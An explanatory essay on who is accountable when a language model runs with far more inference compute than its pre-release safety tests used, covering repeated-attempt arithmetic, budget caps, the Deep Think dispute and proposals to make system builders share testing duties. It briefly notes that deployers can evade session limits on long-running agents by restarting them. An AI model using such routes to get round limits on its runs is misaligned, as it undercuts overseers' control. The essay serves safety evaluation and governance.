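# Who is accountable when a model is run with more inference compute than was tested

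## What an inference budget is and who sets it

A developer (the organisation that builds a large language model and decides on its release) trains the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and people run the model to get answers or work out of it. Engineers call this inference, and the computing power it uses is called inference compute or test-time compute.

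A model's inference budget, the amount of compute it gets to work on a task, is chosen for each task, and the same model can fail with a small budget and succeed with a large one. Before release, developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and each test uses a particular budget. Customers can later use many times more compute. Nobody has settled who should be accountable for what a model can do above the tested budget. The candidates are the developer, the firms that build on or run the model, and the cloud companies that supply the computing power.

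An inference budget is the most inference compute that someone allows for one task, counted in tokens, money or time. The basic unit is the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. A model writes one token at a time and runs the whole sequence through its parameters again for each new one. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of a 200-token answer, which takes 200 passes. Picking a model fixes the parameters and the price per token, but not how many tokens the model will produce. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the output as F(f, x; c), where f is the trained model, x is the input and c is the budget, such as a number of samples, reasoning steps or tool calls. The model f stays frozen while c changes.

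Large inference budgets are fairly recent. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) described a single attempt per problem as the usual limit. When they gave one model 250 attempts per issue instead, the share of software issues it resolved at least once rose from 15.9% to 56%. The same year, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The announcement included a chart showing that o1's score in a hard mathematics competition rose with the compute used on the task. OpenAI soon demonstrated a successor, o3, running on 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

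### Ways of spending compute

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps, then checks and revises them before it answers. Niu and colleagues cite experiments in which accuracy rose as the reasoning got longer, then fell because early mistakes carried forward.

A model that uses tools can use far more tokens. It works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or copies of itself. It writes a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, perhaps thousands of times. The transcript soon becomes longer than the model can read at once, so the scaffold has to shorten it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Whenever the running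 text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. The researchers capped each attempt at between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the test.

The model may also submit several answers within one run, revising between them. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions on their main tests. In one condition the model received only a vague acknowledgement after each submission, and in the other it learned whether the answer was right. Some real tasks provide the second kind of feedback automatically. For example, a model can see whether a program passes its checks or whether a stolen password opens an account.

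Parallel attempts each start from scratch, without access to the others' work. A budget of 100 million tokens can go to one long run or ten shorter ones, and which is better depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the compute across attempts helped even at small budgets on short questions, but on long interactive tasks it helped only near the largest budgets they tried, when each run had enough compute to make progress.

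In a team of agents, by contrast, the copies communicate. They may split up a job, criticise one another's answers or pass drafts from one to the next. Niu and colleagues attribute the gains to differences among the agents in information, tools and typical errors, and warn that agents that miss the same errors confirm each other's mistakes.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Parallel attempts are the one form of spending that a short formula covers. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

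1 − (1 − p)^k

which Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, and most of the field, call pass@k. With p at 1%, ten attempts give a success about 10% of the time. A hundred attempts give about 63%, and 500 give 99%.

The formula also shows that small tests can miss rare successes. McFadyen and colleagues ran five attempts per task under each set of conditions. If a task has a 1% success rate, all five attempts will fail 95% of the time. A tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

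The calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that attempts are independent, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, assumes explicitly. But attempts by one model on one target have much in common, including the gaps in the model's knowledge. Suppose the 1% is an average over many targets, and each attempt has a 2% chance on half of them and no chance on the other half. A hundred attempts then succeed on about 43% of targets instead of 63%, and no number of attempts can raise the figure above half. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training models to vary their answers, gives a rough discount for this. If the outcomes of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then k attempts are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred attempts are equivalent to about nine, and the 63% falls to about 9%.

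The other assumption is that somebody can recognise a success. The formula gives only the chance that at least one of the attempts is good. If a model proposes 500 new drugs, a person still has to check them. An attacker trying to break into a system knows at once when an attempt works, so this assumption is most likely to hold in the area where developers worry about misuse. The attempts are less likely to be independent there, because a live target may notice the first fifty failures and tighten its defences.

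### Who controls what

The developer sets defaults and caps. Anthropic is a useful example because it publishes its controls in detail. *Effort*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists five levels from "low" to "max". Most Claude models default to "high", two of the newer ones default to "medium", and "max" puts no constraint on token use. The level influences how much the model writes but doesn't fix an amount. A hard limit applies to each response, but a long run consists of many responses. Customers can set a task budget for the whole run, which Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes as "a soft hint, not a hard cap".

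Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives firm monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard customer tiers, and none for customers on custom terms. It also limits tokens per minute. These limits apply to an organisation's total traffic rather than to each problem, so a customer may spend a whole month's allowance on one problem. The $200,000 cap would allow a billion tokens at any average price below $200 per million.

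A compute host is a cloud company that rents out chips or serves models on its own machines. Amazon's Bedrock service limits tokens per minute and per day for each account, model and region, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*. These quotas are generous. In February 2026, AWS raised the default for one Claude model in its US government regions to 5 million tokens per minute, matching its commercial regions, according to *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026). At that rate, an account can use a billion tokens in 200 minutes. The default daily quota is the per-minute quota times the minutes in a day, or 7.2 billion tokens, though new accounts may start lower.

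The host does learn something about its heavy users. AWS asks customers who want a higher quota to briefly describe their use case and projected token use, and *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock* lists payment history and fraudulent usage among the reasons AWS may change an account's quotas. But AWS does not set the limits on every service that carries its name. Anthropic manages the limits on Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*.

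The deployer, an organisation that runs someone else's model for its own purposes or customers, decides the total inference compute for one task. Its software sends a request, reads the reply and decides whether to send another, in a loop that can run ten times or ten million. If the deployer's own code summarises the history between requests, Anthropic's server has no record of what the run has already used, so the deployer's code has to supply that figure for the advisory task budget. A deployer that adds a scaffold or other parts, so that the result can do more than the model alone, is also a system builder. The developer and host can see which account requests come from, but only the deployer knows for certain which requests serve the same task.

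With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the user sets the inference budget and can override the developer's defaults. The user is still limited by money and access to chips. Forethought argues that if a model needs vast inference compute to be impressive, users must pay for that compute themselves, which makes the free download both less useful and less dangerous. A user who rents chips still depends on a host, but the host sells machine hours and may have no token count to cap.

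### Why a test has to fix a budget

An agent that has not yet succeeded can nearly always try something else, so a test with no limit would almost never record a failure. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) limited context, turns, tool calls, output tokens and time, with the limits chosen after pilot runs. About two thirds of the attempts to repair a code repository still ended because they hit the context or turn limit, and the researchers added a second, larger budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) allowed 5 million tokens and ten hours per run, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) allowed 2.5 million or 5 million tokens.

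Cost is the other reason developers limit inference budgets in tests. One of the hacking tests that McFadyen and colleagues used has 71 tasks, with five attempts at each and a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, so one model could use up to 17.75 billion tokens on that test. Multiplying the cap by a hundred would raise the maximum to nearly 1.8 trillion, and a developer has many tests to run before a release date.

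Every safety test has an evaluated budget, the inference budget at which the testers ran it. Comparing these budgets takes care because testers count tokens differently. *Agent in a Bottle* counts an output token as two fresh input tokens, and an input token stored from earlier as a tenth of a fresh one. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens equally. They also point out that a failure at a single budget is ambiguous, because the model may be incapable of the task or may have run out of tokens. The difference matters because developers compare such results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or withhold the model.

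### An invented case, and three senses of accountability

Suppose a developer tests a new model's hacking ability at 10 million tokens per attempt, finds it below the capability threshold and releases the model. A security firm then buys access through a cloud host, writes its own scaffold and uses 1 billion tokens on one target, a hundred times the evaluated budget. At the Bedrock rate above, this takes an afternoon and doesn't exceed any cap.

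How well the developer's test predicts that afternoon's results depends on how the firm spends the tokens. If it runs a hundred separate attempts of 10 million tokens each, the test measured the same kind of attempt, and anyone who accepts the two assumptions can extrapolate from it. A 1% chance per attempt, which a handful of trials would probably have missed, becomes a 63% chance across all hundred. If the firm instead uses the tokens for one enormous run with summaries along the way, or for a team of agents that share their findings, the formula no longer applies and someone would have to measure the results directly.

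"Who is accountable?" can mean three things here, and people who appear to disagree are sometimes answering different versions.

Accountability may mean a duty to test what the model can do at a billion tokens before anyone relies on it or uses it in an attack. The developer knows the model best and can test it before release, but it does not have the firm's scaffold, which may not exist yet. The firm has the scaffold but may lack expertise in measuring dangerous abilities.

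Accountability may mean a duty to monitor runs in progress and to slow or stop a worrying one. The host is well placed to see how many tokens a run uses, and so is the developer if the traffic passes through its systems. Neither can easily tell an authorised security exercise from a crime by token volume alone. The firm using the model knows the run's purpose, but it will not report itself if it has bad intentions.

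Accountability may also mean liability, the obligation to pay compensation or a penalty after harm has occurred. If the agent gets into the target and wipes a hospital's records, the hospital will want to know whom to sue, regardless of what anyone tested or monitored. A lawmaker could require the developer to test at a billion tokens and still make the security firm pay for the hospital's losses, or a host might have to monitor heavy use without owing the hospital anything.

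## The view that developers answer for every budget users can reach

On this view, the developer in the invented case should have known what its model could do with a billion tokens, because customers could buy that many. The claim is mainly about the duty to test, not about liability. Before release, a developer should find out what the model can do at any inference budget its customers can reach, and should withhold the model or add safeguards if the results are bad.

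The developer knows the model best and has versions of it that nobody else can use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found in late 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI reported using "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual refusals. A customer who tests the released model for hacking ability may learn only that it declines to help.

Developers also earn money from the extra compute, and those that promote heavy use can hardly call it unforeseeable. Anthropic sets no standard monthly spending cap for customers on custom terms, and Google sells a high-compute mode and advertises that mode's scores.

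Finally, only the developer can decide not to release the model. Everyone else acts after that decision, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Testing before release is also efficient, since one good test by the developer can serve thousands of deployers who would otherwise have to run their own or go without.

### Noam Brown's argument

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, made the best-known case for testing at much larger inference budgets in a June 2026 essay. He discussed the essay in several talks and on an episode of the No Priors podcast, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026).

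Brown's (2026) lecture slides in *RL for LLMs* begin with games. Research groups used to compete at computer poker by building ever larger models. In 2015 a program from Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost. Brown then turns to planning, in which the program computes during play. Planning also helped the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength only with search switched on.

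Language models had no equally general way to use extra compute. One early method was to generate many answers and pick the most common. It raised the score of a model called Minerva on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score had nearly stopped rising before the model reached 100 answers. A success curve plots how often a model succeeds against the inference compute it was given, and the part where more compute adds almost nothing is called a plateau. Reasoning models kept improving over a larger range of compute. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's gold-medal model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Scaffolds now keep models working for days or weeks.

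Brown concludes that a single score gives little information about a model, and calls current safety evaluations "broken" for this reason. Testers typically spend less than $100 on inference, while a dedicated state actor can easily spend $10 million.

That is a gap of at least 100,000 times. If a $100 attempt at an attack has one chance in 100,000 of working, a tester would almost certainly not see it work. An attacker with $10 million could make 100,000 attempts and, if the attempts were independent, would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

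Brown's two figures are round numbers, and some testers spend more. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which costs more than $100 if the average price is above $1 per million tokens. But they agree with Brown about the general pattern and write that many evaluations still report results at one restrictive budget.

In the abstract of the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that testers plot performance against compute instead of publishing one number. Brown also proposes that developers update their preparedness frameworks, which are their published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to allow for realistic high-compute use. Brown adds in the lecture that safety evaluations should project test-time compute, meaning that testers should estimate results at budgets they have not run.

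Falling prices are another reason to run some expensive tests. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. If so, a developer that pays for a few very large runs learns what ordinary customers will soon be able to do, and has time to prepare. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument holds as long as prices keep falling quickly. It also applies to dangers that no attacker can afford yet.

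### The Deep Think release

A dispute in February 2026 showed how unclear the developer's duty is when a company sells more compute as a product. Google released a major upgrade to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini models, on 12 February (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*). According to an earlier Google post, Deep Think explores several hypotheses in parallel. Subscribers to the Google AI Ultra plan got the upgrade immediately, and selected researchers, engineers and companies could apply for API access.

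*Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google's announcement of the upgrade, reported scores of 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The previous version had scored 41.0% and 45.1%. Google also published a note on its benchmark methods, but the announcement contained no safety results.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, asked publicly whether he had missed the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. He complained that companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny while those that publish nothing escape it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports Google's reply in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026). After correcting an initial statement, Google said that the added capability did not trigger its safety framework's requirements, and that it had run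 additional safety tests anyway and would share them soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but called both the reasoning and the delay unacceptable.

Brown defended Google, a competitor of his own employer, in posts that Mowshowitz reproduces. He thought the critics had missed the real problem, which was that anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for still more inference compute could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's. The missing card for this one product therefore mattered little. Developers had written most preparedness frameworks around 2023, before extra inference compute helped much. Brown proposed measuring what a model can do with, for example, $1,000 of inference and a really good scaffold. If companies did that routinely, releasing Deep Think would probably not have affected safety meaningfully, apart from giving casual users easier access to good scaffolds.

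Mowshowitz replied that the developer should test either way. If Google's scaffold was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a comparable scaffold when it first released the model, and OpenAI and Anthropic should do the same with theirs. If Google's scaffold was appreciably better, it needed its own tests. He added that much of the effort in using large amounts of compute goes into working out how to use it. Once a company packages the method, a customer can get $1,000 worth of reasoning for $1,000 without doing any engineering.

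This seems right, and it fits Brown's proposal better than Brown's defence of Google. The claim that outsiders could already do as well excuses a missing test only if somebody has tested what outsiders can do.

The facts also support Brown's example less than they first seemed to. According to Mowshowitz, the upgrade ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google released later that month, and not on the existing Gemini 3 Pro with a better scaffold, as he and others had assumed. Outsiders therefore could not have rebuilt the product from the Gemini model that Google had already documented. They might have matched it by spending more on another company's model, but nobody could know that without comparing the two.

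The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), also published in February, reported safety results for Deep Think. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, had run its full set of evaluations with a focus on Deep Think mode. In four areas, including biological and chemical weapons, the model stayed below the "alert thresholds" that the company uses as early warnings. In hacking, it passed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but stayed below the capability threshold.

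The hacking tests compared the model with and without Deep Think. Deep Think did considerably worse once the testers accounted for inference costs, and even at "high levels of inference" they saw no sign that it was more capable than the ordinary mode. This way of using compute helped a lot on reasoning puzzles but apparently did not help with hacking. That is reassuring about the release and counts against assuming that a higher reasoning score always means a more dangerous product, but Google could only find this out by testing.

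The model card gives no figure for "high levels of inference", in tokens or dollars, so readers can't tell which budgets its reassurance covers. The AI research results are even harder to interpret, because Google DeepMind gives no score for Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think. With Deep Think, the model averaged 1.27 on a set of research-engineering tasks, on a scale that adjusts for human performance, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Readers can't tell how much of that gain came from the extra compute. For more detail, the card refers them to a November 2025 report, which covers the older model.

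Google had treated earlier high-compute modes differently. It published a separate card for the previous generation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which described a comprehensive review under the company's safety framework, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. In November 2025, Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it was giving Deep Think to safety testers before subscribers. Three months later, it released the upgrade and published the safety results afterwards.

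Documentation has also come late outside Google and outside high-compute modes. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released Deep Research, a product that searches and reads at length before it answers, weeks before publishing its system card. Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson told the magazine that the model had been tested before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". A company can therefore meet a duty to test and still leave its customers without the results when they start using the model.

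### What developers commit to and report

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, states that in evaluations "we seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". The aim is to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model, which is close to what Brown wants. But the framework sets no minimum inference budget and doesn't require the company to publish the budget it used.

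Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It looks for such changes at the end of a round of post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training.

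A customer who raises the budget from 10 million tokens to a billion doesn't create a new version or complete any training, so nothing in this procedure would automatically prompt a new assessment. The company says it may test more often if progress is eroding its safety margin, and that it tries to learn from monitoring after release. Either could lead it to look again at heavy use, but both leave the decision to the company.

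The framework also explains why a developer should test generously. Other actors may put far more effort than the developer into elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do, so Google DeepMind accepts that its evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does. That exception is plausible for a company with Google's resources, but it would be much less plausible for a small developer whose customers have more compute than it has.

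Larger budgets also complicate the common shortcut of relying on a stronger model's test results for a weaker one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results of Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is less capable. This works if Pro is better at every budget that users can reach. But a cheaper model that gets many more attempts for the same money might overtake the stronger one on some tasks, and a comparison at one budget would not show this.

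Google DeepMind's reports have since become much longer. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with nine for the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. It has separate sections on elicitation for hacking, elicitation for manipulation, independent external testing, and monitoring after launch.

The Future of Life Institute used the European Union's Code of Practice to compare what eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had reported by late 2025 about elicitation for one model each. Three of the eight had reported something about inference compute.

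| Model | Hacking tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits; resets and automatic summaries in one test | Five attempts at long virology tasks; extended reasoning in biology and alignment tests |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Twelve attempts | Several attempts at software and machine-learning tasks |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts | 50 retries in tests for deception; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours in AI research |

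All three companies gave their models more than one quick try, but the budgets in the table are small compared with what a customer can buy. If a model succeeds at a task 22% of the time, twelve attempts will still all fail in about one test in twenty. Fifty attempts will all fail about as often if the success rate is about 6%. Google DeepMind divided the time in two different ways in its AI research tests, but both come to about 32 hours in total.

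The number of attempts is also a poor measure of compute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports benchmark scores from a single attempt unless it states otherwise. One attempt by Deep Think contains several parallel lines of reasoning, so it may use far more compute than one attempt by an ordinary model. To compare tests, readers also need the number of tokens or the cost.

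Test coverage also varies between dangers. The Future of Life Institute noted in an earlier edition, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), that OpenAI reported twelve attempts at hacking challenges but often only one at tests of self-improvement (a model's ability to do AI research). For multiple-choice biology questions, OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers, the method that plateaued in Brown's example.

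The institute found no mention of these elicitation methods for the other five companies (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). Some of the models it examined, including Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are open-weight. Their developers can't lower users' budgets after release, so on this view they had the most reason to test large budgets beforehand.

### Cost, unknown scaffolds and long-running agents

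One objection to this view is cost. The 71-task hacking test in the previous section takes 355 attempts per model, which costs $35,500 at $100 per attempt. At Brown's $10 million per attempt, it would cost $3.55 billion to test one model for one kind of danger. No developer will do that before each release, and a law that required it would effectively ban releases.

Brown doesn't ask developers to run every task at every budget. Testers can run the full set of tasks at a small budget and a few of them at much larger ones, then draw a success curve and estimate the rest. Ten attempts at $100,000 each would cost $1 million, which the largest developers can afford. How far to trust these estimates is a separate problem, but a developer that has tested at three or four budgets knows more than one that has tested at a single small one.

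A smaller developer may not have $1 million to spend on testing. The view implies that such a developer should not release a model whose dangerous uses it can't afford to examine, which would favour the richest companies. A softer rule would require large tests only for models that come close to a capability threshold at ordinary budgets. This would save money, but it could miss a model that looks harmless with little compute and improves steeply with more.

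Scaffolds raise a different difficulty. A developer can expect customers to use more compute, since it sets the prices and sees the bills, but it can't foresee every way they will use it. A year after release, someone may invent a method of dividing work among agents that no earlier test could have included.

This objection doesn't apply where the developer built the scaffold itself, as with Deep Think. It is weak where the method was already public at release, because the developer could have tried it. For methods invented after release, the most anyone can fairly ask is that the developer keep watching and retest when a much better one appears. A rule that requires reassessment only for new model versions would miss these improvements, because the scaffold changes while the model stays the same. Even a diligent developer may never see a scaffold that a customer keeps private.

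The hardest objection is that testing the largest budgets could take too long. Brown considers a model that can keep a trillion tokens in view and work for months. He points out that the only way to know for certain how it will behave after a month is to run it for a month. Spending more money wouldn't shorten the test much, because each step in a chain of reasoning depends on the one before. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, so a three-month test of the first model, started when it was ready for release, would have ended at about the time its successor came out.

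Developers could limit how long customers' agents run until longer tests are complete, but a deployer can evade such a limit by saving the agent's notes and starting a new session. A more practical approach is for the developer to start its own long-running agents before release and leave them running. These agents would always have been running longer than any customer's, so a problem that emerges in the third month would appear in the developer's runs first. This warning would be useful only if the developer's agents were doing similar work with similar scaffolds, and if the developer could act on it. The developer could restrict access to a model on its own servers within hours, but with an open-weight model it could do little more than publish its findings.

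## The view that whoever builds the stronger system shares responsibility

Only the customer can test a scaffold that the customer keeps private. This suggests that the developer should test the model, and anyone who turns it into something much stronger should test the result. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, June 2026) argues for this approach. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and the other two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford.

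### Non-model gains

Safety rules for AI mostly assume that a model's abilities come from the compute and data used to train it. Goemans and colleagues call improvements from other sources "non-model gains" and describe three main kinds.

Inference gain comes from running a model with more compute. For example, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

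Systems gain comes from what someone builds around a model or adds to it after standard training, such as tools, elaborate prompts, a team of agents or fine-tuning (extra training for a narrow job). Google's Big Sleep, which combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, became the first language-model agent to find a "zero day", a security flaw unknown to the software's makers.

Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as a government's secret list of software flaws. Outsiders can hardly estimate the gain because the owners of these assets don't share them.

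These gains often occur together. The security firm in the invented case has both a systems gain, from its own scaffold, and an inference gain, from using a hundred times the evaluated budget. If it also kept a private collection of undisclosed flaws, it would have all three gains.

Goemans and colleagues argue that testing before release may become "structurally inefficient" if developers rely on it alone. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but a scaffold is cheap by comparison, and anyone can copy a published one. Before release, a developer could test many combinations of scaffold, budget and data that nobody will ever use, while a firm with a finished product has only one combination to test.

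The paper still recommends that developers test their models, including with standard scaffolds and larger inference budgets. But it recommends estimating what someone could get a model to do with given resources and time, rather than the most the model could ever do, which is becoming too hard to find.

Their proposal for builders, which they call system governance, would exempt most products. A language-learning app or a customer-service agent doesn't extend what AI can do, and existing law may be enough for such products. When a builder's additions provide "significant uplift", as in a coding assistant far more capable than its base model, the builder is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risks. It could run evaluations and add safeguards, much as developers do now. The authors think this matters most in coding, AI research and cybersecurity. They don't say how much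 uplift counts as significant.

The authors' employer, Google, has an interest in the proposal because it would benefit if other firms took on part of the testing. However, Google would also carry some of the new burdens, since it builds systems such as Big Sleep and rents out computing power, and the authors discuss duties for cloud companies too. The more serious worry is that a start-up competing with Google may lack the safety teams Google already has. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with licensing, which could favour established companies.

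### What outsiders have added to other companies' models

The best-documented case is Poetiq, a company founded by former Google DeepMind scientists. It built a scaffold that has a model propose a solution to a puzzle, then repeatedly check and revise it. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, verified the results on ARC-AGI-2. The scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

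The scaffold therefore cost about 38 times as much to run, and some of the improvement must be inference gain. But Google's own high-compute product, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45% at $77.16 per problem, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq, an outside company, got a better result for about 40% of that price. It also reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task, so the method was not tied to one developer's model.

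Poetiq's lead was brief and limited in scope. ARC Prize said that the scaffolds it had seen of this kind were specific to one domain. The Decoder reports that Poetiq agreed this was true of its puzzle solver but said the broader system behind it was meant for general use. Google's upgraded Deep Think overtook Poetiq less than three months after Poetiq announced its result.

A more general scaffold produced a larger gain in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules players must discover, with higher scores for using fewer moves. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100%. In AVO, one agent works through the task with a lasting memory, and a supervisor can intervene if progress stalls. NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up software for its chips, and changed only the tools and the evaluation to adapt it to the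 games. Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, reached 99.95% with the same model, and its makers published the code.

These builders probably added less than the full 70-point rise from the 30% baseline to 100%. The baseline comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reports a test at only one effort level because time was short. ARC Prize also uses a deliberately plain scaffold. The public games may be easier than the official test, too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official test with the same scaffold. These factors could not explain the whole rise, however.

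The choice of scaffold makes much less difference to ordinary programming. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three popular scaffolds, also called harnesses, and reran the same combinations to see how much the results varied by chance. Four of the models attempted 445 tasks, and the difference between two scaffolds was within 5 percentage points in eight of twelve comparisons. On a separate set of 45 harder tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered 13% of the outcomes, as did rerunning the same scaffold. However, a few pairings of model and scaffold did matter. OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 points with another.

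Other studies of programming had similar results. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that complex scaffolds generally add less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that developers' own published scores were ahead of the best open-source results for the same generation of models by 2 to 4%, so on these tasks outsiders hadn't found anything that the developers had missed.

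This supports the claim that most builders don't extend what AI can do, but it is weak evidence about the few who might. Liu and Han gave the models one attempt per task in each run, far below the budgets at issue here. Claude Opus 5.5 also passed at least 93% of the larger set in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. On longer research and engineering tasks, *AutoLab* (2026) found that one model's average score ranged from 0.21 to 0.64 depending on the scaffold, and its cost varied more than fivefold.

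A builder can also start from a cheap model that nobody considers dangerous. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes a process that specialises an open-weight model for one kind of work by changing its data, its scaffold and the model itself. On a legal benchmark, the company's system fully completed 40.5% of tasks at $0.92 each, compared with 18.5% at $6.40 each for Claude Opus 5.5. If someone can do the same for hacking, a developer's reassuring test of the original model will be little evidence that the specialised system is safe.

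### When the deployer only changes a setting

The argument for sharing responsibility mostly doesn't cover a deployer who raises the inference budget of an unmodified model, because that deployer hasn't built anything. Goemans and colleagues recommend system governance for systems gain. For inference gain, they look to better testing by developers, to cloud companies and to organisations' internal policies, such as an additional review before deploying a model with extended reasoning. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), the most detailed study of rules for builders, excludes anyone who uses a model as it is.

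The duty to test seems to fall on the developer, which offered the larger compute budget and could have tried it before release, whereas the deployer contributed only money. The deployer may still have some accountability in the other two senses, because it chose to start the run, knows what the run is for and can stop it.

However, changing a setting can improve performance more than most scaffolds do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of turning on two options available to ordinary customers. One let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarised a long history instead of dropping the oldest part. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. A rule that applied only to heavy compute use would not cover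 an improvement like this.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a later model at different levels of reasoning effort. With the standard scaffold, raising the effort from "low" to "max" increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7% and reduced the total bill from about $38,000 to $26,000. With a scaffold that used OpenAI's features for managing long conversations, the model scored at least 96.7% at every effort level. In this case, stating the compute budget used in testing would be almost meaningless without describing the scaffold and settings.

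Responsibility could depend on whether the developer was able to run the same configuration before release. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, drew a similar line when deciding what counts as a fair score. The Decoder reports that he accepts general-purpose settings that all API users can access and nobody developed for the test, provided that the settings and cost are clearly reported. By this standard, OpenAI is responsible for testing both of its options, and Poetiq is responsible for testing its own scaffold.

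Some cases fall in between. If the security firm writes a short loop that sends the same request a hundred times, it has technically built a scaffold. But the developer could have written that loop in a few minutes and roughly estimated its effect with the formula for repeated attempts, so it would be odd to treat the firm as a system builder. It would make much more sense to do so if the firm built a team of agents that divide up a target and share what they learn.

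### Choosing which builders to regulate

Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another organisation's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other techniques. There are many of them. In 2023, the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows such modifications, grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000. Downstream developers range from individuals to multinational corporations, and some intend harm. No regulator could supervise them all, and one set of rules wouldn't suit them.

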